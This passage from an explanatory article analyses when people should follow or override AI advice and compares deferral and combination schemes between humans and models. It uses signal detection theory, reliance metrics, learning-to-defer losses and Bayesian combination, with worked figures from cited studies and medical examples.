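In the running example, h(1 − a) is 80 cases in 1,000 and a(1 − h) is 180. Overriding the aid therefore improves accuracy only if the user rejects wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they reject right advice. Someone who rejects half of the wrong advice must reject no more than 22% of the right advice. When errors are correlated, the actual numbers of the two kinds of disagreement replace the 80 and the 180.

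### How well people discriminate

*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, applies this analysis to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases. The next table converts the paper's rounded averages into cases per 1,000.

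| | AI right, person wrong at first | AI wrong, person right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 210 | 130 |
| Person follows the AI | 71 (34%) | 26 (20%) |
| Person overrides the AI | 139 (66%) | 104 (80%) |

People rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice. They therefore accepted 34% of the right advice (the hit rate) and 20% of the wrong advice (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d' of about 0.4. An unbiased judge with that d' would classify 58% of recommendations correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

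People were also strongly biased towards rejecting the AI's advice. They made 104 correct overrides and 139 mistaken ones, so they got about 35 fewer cases right (3.5 percentage points) than if they had always followed the AI. To break even, they needed to reject wrong advice at 1.6 times the rate they rejected right advice, but they rejected it at only 1.2 times that rate.

The next table shows how much each weakness matters. For the same mix of disagreements, it gives the gain or loss in percentage points compared with always following the AI.

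| d' for advice | Bias of these participants | No bias | Best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −3.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| 2 | +4.9 | +7.6 | +7.8 |

At a d' of 0.4, most of the loss comes from the bias. With the best threshold, a user would reject about 18% of the wrong advice and 9% of the right advice, but would do only half a point better than by always following the AI. Telling people to follow the AI more often could therefore remove the loss, but to gain much, they would have to get better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

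These calculations use averages, which hide large differences between tasks and people. Averaging people with different biases also tends to make d' look lower than a typical person's. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind by comparing the two groups. In some of the other datasets, people gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

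### A second person as tie-breaker

In the tie-breaker scheme that Berger and colleagues propose, people don't have to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing either answer. The researchers simulated this by combining the AI's answers with every possible pair of people's unaided answers to the same case.

The scheme was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, twice as often as people given the AI's advice adopted it in such cases. But the second person also sided with the AI in 53% of the disputes where it was wrong.

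On these figures, the tie-breakers would make about 61 correct overrides and 61 mistaken ones per 1,000 cases, so the scheme would be about as accurate as the AI alone. It also requires a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. It is therefore most attractive where people must take part in the decision for legal or ethical reasons.

The tie-breakers added so little because they often made the same errors as the AI. Judging by the table of disagreements, people were right in about 69% of all cases, but the tie-breakers were right in only 47% of the disputes where the AI was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the scheme would have been right more than 80% of the time.

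The benefit of a tie-breaker depends on that person's skill. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided them into low, middle and high performers. Compared with giving the first person advice, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher with a high performer as tie-breaker and 1 to 3 points lower with a low performer. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and ask senior doctors to settle disputes.

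The scheme fails when people are close to guessing. In one dataset, people could tell real hotel reviews from fake ones 51% of the time, and the AI could 87% of the time. Showing people the AI's answer and its accuracy was 6 points better than using a tie-breaker, and following the AI every time would have been better still.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most studies do not report a d' for advice. They measure "appropriate reliance", which usually means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten counted overreliance and underreliance in the traditional way, from the advice and the final decision. Another ten also took the user's first answer into account and used two rates:

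- Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that users adopt after first giving a wrong answer. In a yes-or-no task, this is the hit rate.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that users reject after first giving the right answer. This is one minus the false-alarm rate.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the hit rate by the false-alarm rate to get an "appropriate reliance ratio". The next table gives these measures for the participants in the ten datasets, for a user with the same d' and the best bias, and for a user who always follows the AI.

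| | Participants | Same d', best bias | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 34% | 91% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 18% | 0% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 77.5% | 77% |

The ratio ranks the least accurate of the three users highest. People can raise the ratio by rejecting nearly all advice, because the false-alarm rate then falls faster than the hit rate. The two separate rates are more informative, but telling which user decides best also requires knowing how common each kind of disagreement is.

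Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction in the usual definition. Suppose a user of the 90% aid makes 30 correct overrides and 50 mistaken ones in 1,000 cases, and so gets 880 right. The user has accepted 70 wrong recommendations and rejected 50 right ones, so overreliance looks like the larger problem. Yet the user would have gotten 900 right by following the aid every time.

Guo and colleagues' alternative splits the gap between the user's performance and an ideal decision-maker's into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the user does.

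For example, user A from the section on confidence could get 930 decisions right by overriding the 90% aid only in the 84 disagreements where they felt sure. If they instead overrode it in 84 disagreements chosen at random, they would get about 868 right. The loss of 62 would all be discrimination loss, because they would still follow the aid as often as the ideal user. If they overrode it in all 260 disagreements, they would get 800 right, and the loss of 130 would all be reliance loss.

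Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this did little harm. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is uncertain because, in the main estimate, the ideal decision-maker learned from the same answers used to score it, although a more cautious method led to the same conclusions. The contrast with the ten datasets makes sense because how often people follow an aid matters less when it is no more accurate than they are.

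Scoring by outcome also counts reasonable choices as errors, as it did with the loan officer described earlier. A user who always follows the 90% aid because they have no other evidence will accept 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases, and each will count as overreliance. Scoring by outcome can also give almost perfect scores to people who are often wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people with an aid that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can check perfectly. Both accept only its right answers, so both have almost perfect reliance scores. But one is right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%, so their accuracies with the aid are 82% and 55%.

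Accuracy alone also does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same accuracy can result from very different behaviour. If an aid is better than chance, even people who cannot tell its good advice from its bad become more accurate by following it more often. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy could mistake this for better judgement.

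The aid's accuracy limits how often a user can override it and still beat it. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a user who overrides it in more than 20% of cases cannot beat it, because fewer than half of those overrides can be right. But in a short experiment, a user who can't tell good advice from bad can beat the aid by luck. If an aid gets 7 of 10 cases right and a user overrides 3 at random, the user has an 18% chance of doing better.

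### Whether explanations help

There is little evidence that an aid's explanations help users see when it is wrong, although many designers hope they will. Berger and colleagues examined 16 experimental conditions in which participants saw explanations and found no clear overall improvement in how well people told good advice from bad. Specialist dermatologists, for instance, were no more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice.

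Explanations often make people follow an AI's advice more, whether the advice is good or bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants follow the advice more but did not make them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their accuracy still improved, which is possible because most of the advice was right.

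The AI in this experiment combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications, and some participants saw both. Seeing both made participants follow the advice more when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate either way, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. In real systems a conflict may well be a sign of error, but the experiment does not show whether people would learn to use it.

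*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) reported similar results for information about the system itself. In this earlier experiment, 175 adults were asked to identify similar-looking animals and compare the sizes of crowds. Short videos described the AI's training data, its design, its past performance and the numbers behind its current answer. All four kinds of information made people follow both right and wrong recommendations more, even though some of the numbers showed that the AI was unsure.

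Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw either fixed or interactive explanations from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. With fixed explanations, participants made correct overrides in 4.1% of cases and mistaken ones in 10.0%. Overriding equally often at random would have produced about 4.6% correct and 9.5% mistaken overrides. With interactive explanations, participants made correct overrides in 2.7% of cases and mistaken ones in 9.4%.

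Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the user verify the answer. If an aid reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, the user can check the answer in seconds by tracing the path. If an aid classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that led it to do so, the user learns how it reached its answer but not whether the answer is right, because an aid can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.

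Fok and Weld's survey of 29 results fits this theory. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks.

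A more recent study, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), supports them. It tested citations that let people inspect the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about data. Compared with no explanation, the citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate, which is consistent with better discrimination. The two results came from separate experiments and concern ratings, not decisions to follow or override.

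Other remedies make people think harder about the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists several that improved reliance in at least one study, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing" (designing the task so that people must engage with the case before accepting an answer). Explanations based on examples or on the features the AI used had no effect. Nearly all the studies tested laypeople.

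Understanding how the aid works in general may help people more than an explanation of each answer. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved people's performance with it. With such knowledge, a user can recognize the kinds of case the aid handles badly, even when nobody can verify the answer at the time, as when a judge must predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

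## Letting an algorithm decide who decides

People often side with the aid in the wrong cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. Assisted people did best in only 16 of them. One response is to have a rule, instead of the user, choose between the user's judgement and the aid's, or combine them.

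Such rules come in three main designs. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and a person handles the rest. Learning to defer also accounts for how likely the person is to be right in each case. In statistical combination, the person and the model both judge every case, and a formula merges their answers.

### Selective prediction

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case on costs c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer only if

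p ≥ 1 − c

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this approach to work by Chow in 1970. If the case goes to a user who is right 80% of the time, c is the user's 20% error rate and the confidence threshold is 80%.

A higher bar lowers the model's error rate on the cases it answers, but also lowers its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers. The next table shows this trade-off for the 90% aid in the running example, assuming its confidence is calibrated and its evidence follows the standard signal-detection model. The last column gives the combined result when a user decides the remaining cases and gets 80% of them right.

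| Confidence bar | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Correct decisions in 1,000, with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (answers everything) | 100% | 10% | 900 |
| 80% | 80% | 4.2% | 927 |
| 90% | 68% | 2.4% | 920 |
| 95% | 56% | 1.3% | 905 |
| 99% | 31% | 0.3% | 860 |

The total is highest at a bar of 80%, as Chow's rule implies. A clinic whose staff can read only 100 scans in every 1,000 would instead fix the coverage at 90% and use whatever bar produces that coverage.

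At the 80% bar, the aid passes 195 cases to the user. The aid would have got 66% of them right, so passing them on helps only if the user does better. If the user also finds them hard and gets only 60% right, the total falls to 888 correct answers, fewer than if the aid had answered every case.

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* reports a case where the design worked. The algorithm made confident pneumonia diagnoses for more than half of the test X-rays, and a group of radiologists diagnosed the others together. This combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the AI models alone.

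### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses one cost for every case, although a person may be excellent at some kinds of case and poor at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed training the model to account for the person's behaviour. They found in experiments that this could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the people receiving the cases were inconsistent or biased.

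Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together. The classifier h gives an answer, and the rejector r is 1 if the person should decide and 0 if the model should. If x is what the model can observe, y the right answer and m the person's answer, the loss to minimise is

L(h, r) = P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1)

The first term is the share of all cases in which the model decides and is wrong, and the second is the share in which the person decides and is wrong. The best rule is to defer whenever

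P(person is right, given x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right, given x)

This rule resembles the one for users who compare their confidence with the aid's, but the system makes the comparison before the person has seen the case. It can account for the person's private information only on average. For example, radiologists may do well on cloudy X-rays because the patient's history usually helps. The system can learn that they do well on such X-rays, but it can't use the details of a particular patient's history. If the person's time is costly, the designer can subtract that cost from the left-hand side.

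Training the two functions together matters when the model cannot be accurate on every kind of case. Suppose a person is right on 95% of 600 common scans but only 60% of 400 unusual ones. A model trained alone is right on 85% of both kinds, so the pair does best when the person reads the common scans and the model reads the unusual ones, which gives 570 + 340 = 910 correct decisions. A model trained to complement the person might be right on 98% of the unusual scans and 60% of the common ones. Its overall accuracy falls to about 75%, but the pair gets 570 + 392 = 962 right.

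### Why training needs a substitute loss

The loss above counts mistakes, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves the loss unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly with the model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising such a mistake-counting loss directly is computationally intractable for most kinds of model.

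Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimise a smooth substitute:

substitute loss = −ln q(y) − [1 if the person was right, 0 if not] × ln q(defer)

Here q is the probability the model assigns to each option, including "defer". When the person was wrong, only the first term remains, and the model learns the right answer as usual. When the person was right, the model can lower its loss by assigning more probability to the right answer or to deferring.

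With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss produces the best rule. If the best answer has a 78% chance of being right and the person has a 90% chance, the trained model puts 0.78/1.9, or 41%, on the answer and 0.9/1.9, or 47%, on deferring, so it defers.

The second term requires the person's answer and the right answer for each training case. Much of the later research tries to relax this demanding requirement or to improve the substitute. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains that training with the early substitutes might not find a perfect division of the cases, even if the kind of model in use could make one. A 2023 alternative fixed this problem, but its inventors could not show that it also led to the best rule in general. The 2024 paper addresses loss functions with both properties.

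*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* covers systems that choose among several people or models. In its two-stage version, the predictor already exists and only the deferral rule needs training, which suits a hospital that has bought an aid it cannot retrain. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites work on missing human answers, limits on each expert's workload, and conditions that change over time.

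### Combining both judgements

Deferral ignores one of the two judgements in every case. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use both. Their formula is Bayes' rule:

P(true class is j) ∝ P(this person gives this label when the true class is j) × model's probability for j

The sign ∝ means the products still need to be divided by their total so that they add up to 100%. The first factor comes from a record of the person's past answers, and the second is the model's probability, corrected for overconfidence.

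In one of their examples, a person labels a distorted photograph of a bear "dog". The model gives "bear" a probability of 86%, which calibration lowers to 78%. Combining this with the person's label lowers it to 74%. The next table shows how such a result can arise, using the paper's 78% and 74% for "bear" and invented figures for everything else.

| True class | Model's probability | How often the person says "dog" | Product | Combined probability |
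|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 78% | 5% | 3.90% | 74% |
| Dog | 1% | 95% | 0.95% | 18% |
| Anything else | 21% | 2% | 0.42% | 8% |

The person's label makes "dog" 18 times as likely as before, but the model had almost ruled it out.

The other two designs would each use only one judgement of the photograph, either the person's or the model's. People in this experiment were wrong about 10% of the time, so Chow's rule lets the model answer only if it is at least 90% confident. It is 78% confident, so the person decides and the answer is "dog". Learning to defer depends on how often people are right about photographs like this one. If they are right on 90% of them, the system defers and the answer is again "dog". If it has learned that people are right on only 70% of distorted bears, the model answers "bear" without consulting the person.

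In a yes-or-no task with independent errors, combining the user's and the model's judgments reduces to the confidence rule. The label of a user who is right 80% of the time outweighs the model's only when the model is less than 80% sure. Chow's rule gives the same answers but requires the user to judge only 195 of every 1,000 cases.

Combining the model's and the person's judgments can help more when there are several options, when the person confuses some classes more than others, or when the person also states a confidence. Suppose a model gives a picture a 50% chance of being a cat, 45% a wolf and 5% a dog. The person says "dog", but is known to say this for 40% of wolves, 1% of cats and 95% of dogs. Combining the two gives "wolf" a 77% probability, although the model's first choice was "cat" and the person's was "dog".

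The error rates in Kerrigan and colleagues' two main examples were:

| | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, 10 classes | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Distorted photographs, 16 classes | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Ten photographs with known answers were enough to fit the formula, because the method needs only one number to correct the model's confidence and starts from a sensible guess that the person is about as accurate as the model and equally good at every class. A version that needs no known answers also worked, but it required more human labels.

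Calibration affects the combination's accuracy even though it doesn't change the model's own. When Kerrigan and colleagues made a model overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the model's, because the person's label could rarely change the result. When they made the model underconfident, the combination's error rate approached the person's.

The formula assumes that, given the true class, the person's errors are independent of the model's. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence between the two in their two collections of photographs. But combining two models was often no better than using the better one alone, probably because the models made similar mistakes.

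### When a human-AI pair is the best pair

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) dropped the independence assumption. They also required a person and a model together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of models, a harder test than beating the person or the model alone. Their data consisted of 28,997 judgements by 145 people on 4,800 distorted photographs, along with the answers of five image classifiers, each trained to four different levels.

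In their theory, the accuracy of a pair depends on the skill of its members and the correlation ρ between their evidence. In terms of d', the formula is

d' of the pair = √[(d' of person² + d' of machine² − 2ρ × d' of person × d' of machine) / (1 − ρ²)]

If ρ is 0, this reduces to the earlier formula for sharing graded evidence. In the experiment, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person and a machine therefore had more to add to each other's judgement than two people or two machines did.

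That advantage is enough to put a person in the best pair only if the person and the machine are similarly accurate. Steyvers and colleagues give an illustration with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With those values in a yes-or-no task, the 80% user in the running example belongs in the best pair only if the aid is right between about 75% and 88% of the time. The 90% aid is just above that range, and it would reach 91.2% accuracy with the user and 91.7% with a second aid of the same quality.

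Mixed pairs were also more accurate when the formula received more information. On the most distorted photographs, they were 64% accurate when it received only the labels, and 75% when it also received the machine's and the person's confidence and a record of which classes each tended to confuse. The machine's confidence helped most. Asking people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high helped about as much as the record of confusions, and is much easier to arrange.

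Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) achieved similar gains with a simpler formula in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. The formula adds up the team members' answers, weighting each by the member's confidence and by how informative that member has been in the past. They tested it on neuroscientists and language models, who had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human still improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human did not always help.

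These were Llama 2 models, which Yáñez and colleagues chose over stronger ones because people can contribute little when the model is far better than they are. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) is less encouraging. It derives strict conditions on how human and model errors must be related for collaboration to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

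### Why calibration is not enough

Two calibrated judges still need a shared record, even though each knows how likely they are to be right. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

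The following invented example has 100 cases:

| Judge A's chance of a signal | Judge B's chance of a signal | Cases | Cases with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two calibrated judges assess the same 100 cases. Judge A gives an 80% probability of a signal in 75 cases, of which 60 contain one, and 40% in the other 25, of which 10 do. Judge B's totals are the same. If a probability above 50% counts as answering "signal", each judge is right 75 times. Following the more confident judge in each case gives only 60 right answers, and so does averaging their probabilities. But anyone with a record of both judges' answers to the same cases would notice that there is a signal exactly when the judges agree, and could get all 100 right.

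Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The judges' errors can be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or the designer can learn from joint data how the two behave together. There is also one exception, for complete certainty. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is always right, so one judge can safely make every decision except those where the other is certain the first is wrong. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the judge may be right far less often than that when the other disagrees.

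*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves a related limit. Even the best combination of a person's answer and a model's probabilities is not guaranteed to be calibrated to everything the person knows. Calibrating the model to the person's judgement, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed, can fix this, but combining the two then adds almost nothing.

### Deferral in medicine

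CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, uses an AI tool's confidence scores to draw on the strengths of both the tool and the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at detecting early scarring. The liver system reduced the number of cases radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Its score for ranking patients by severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on internal test cases and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets.

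In other systems, a human still reads every case. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the AI replaced one of two people who read photographs of the back of the eye, and an arbitrator settled disagreements, much as in the tie-breaker scheme. This greatly reduced the amount of human reading, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some of the settings tested.

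### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

A hospital may want the majority opinion of several experts without consulting them all. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the missing votes. It learns which experts tend to vote alike, queries the one whose vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and stops when the risk of misjudging the majority is low enough.

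With five radiologists reading chest X-rays, the algorithm needed an average of 2.55 votes per image to predict the majority without error. A method that treated the experts as interchangeable needed 3.16. With three pathologists reading colon images, the figures were 1.58 and 1.82. Counting votes alone takes at least three votes to establish a majority among five experts and two among three, so the classifier and the known correlations replaced some of the voting. "Without error" means agreement with the majority, which may itself be wrong.

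In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) tested ways to find an expert who would disagree with the AI. On images that divided six physicians, their better method chose a dissenter 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that modelled each physician separately. It also spread requests more evenly among the physicians. But the test involved only 98 images, and a physician who disagrees with the AI may be wrong.

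A system can also divide a single case between the person and the AI. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Language models scored ten aspects of each paper, such as clarity and originality, and the system chose a few aspects for human judgement. It ranked them by a simple product:

value of asking = (effect of the human's judgement on the outcome)² × variation in that judgement that the AI cannot predict

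If the AI always scores originality two points too high, the system can subtract two without asking a human, so a large gap between human and AI scores is not a reason to ask.

With one of the language models, predictions from the AI's scores alone missed the reviewers' average by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements of three aspects of each paper reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 with human judgements of all ten aspects. The system chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance. Requesting human judgements on the aspects where the system expected the AI and the reviewers to disagree most worked much worse.

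These figures are probably too favourable, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract reviewers' judgements from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers new questions, and those reviews came with the scores the system was trying to predict. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and using all the AI and human judgements.

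### Recommendations that complement the user

McLaughlin and Spiess leave the final decision with the user but let the algorithm choose when to give advice and which cases to design that advice for. In an online game, 1,083 participants made 25 hiring decisions each. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% in sales and 40% in communications. An ideal judge who knew only the job or only the personality type would be right 76% of the time.

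| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld where participants should do better alone | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| The same, but withheld where participants should do better alone | 80.1% |

The most successful algorithm ignored engineers when working out its advice, because participants already knew to hire them. Its advice about engineers was therefore sometimes wrong, but participants often overrode it when it was. They rejected 26% of the algorithm's advice and did better than if they had followed all of it. Withholding advice improved results with the ordinary algorithm but not with this one, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

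The participants had a chart of the whole applicant pool, and the designers knew exactly what information each side had. A company would have to learn this from past decisions.

### How people change when the system does

A deferral rule relies on records of how accurate people were before the rule was introduced. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people respond to the whole rule, not just to the individual recommendation. A recommendation to hire means little if the algorithm recommends everyone, and people may decide differently when an algorithm gives no recommendation than when there is no algorithm.

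Someone who receives only the cases a model could not settle may take more care with them, or may assume they are hopeless. The base rate also changes. If 1% of cases contain a signal and both kinds of error are equally bad, the 90% aid with a bar of 80% would pass about 91 of every 10,000 cases to the user, and 37 of those would contain a signal. This raises the user's base rate from 1% to about 40%, and people usually adjust their criterion too little when base rates change.

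A different problem arises when a model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, because nobody checks those cases. Kelly and colleagues simulated a sudden change by switching from clear to distorted photographs halfway through a series. Their system based its predictions on only the 50 most recent examples, so it soon began to collect more votes and continued to match the majority. It could adapt because it was still collecting votes regularly. A system that had almost stopped collecting them would have had little evidence of the change.

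Tan and colleagues recommend sending a random sample of cases for full human review. In the running example, the aid answers 805 of 1,000 cases at the 80% bar. Checking 5% of those, or 40 cases, would normally reveal about two errors. If a new scanner raised the error rate among confident answers to 30%, the same check would reveal about 12.

Random checks also supply joint data, which pair the model's prediction and the clinician's judgement on the same patient, each made without influence from the other, with a later confirmed diagnosis. Hospitals seldom have such data, and what they have becomes outdated when the model or the staff change. This scarcity favours simple formulas like Kerrigan's, which need few examples, over methods that must learn a separate deferral rule for many kinds of case.

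### Workload and responsibility

Asking people fewer questions does not always reduce their work. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer who judges three aspects of a paper still has to read it. Deferral saves more time, since nobody looks at the cases the model decides, but the remaining cases are likely to be harder than average. Combination saves no time if the person must judge every case.

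Responsibility for a decision also becomes less clear. Kelly and colleagues warn that their system can predict a panel's verdict without consulting any of its members, which could lead people to believe that experts had examined the case. They consider the system unsuitable for high-stakes decisions that require human involvement.

Tan and colleagues would always have people judge certain aspects, such as ethics. Their formula never selected ethics because so few reviews mentioned it. They would also leave the final decision to a qualified person who can see which aspects no human has judged. That person can reject the system's recommendation, and so has to decide when to override it.
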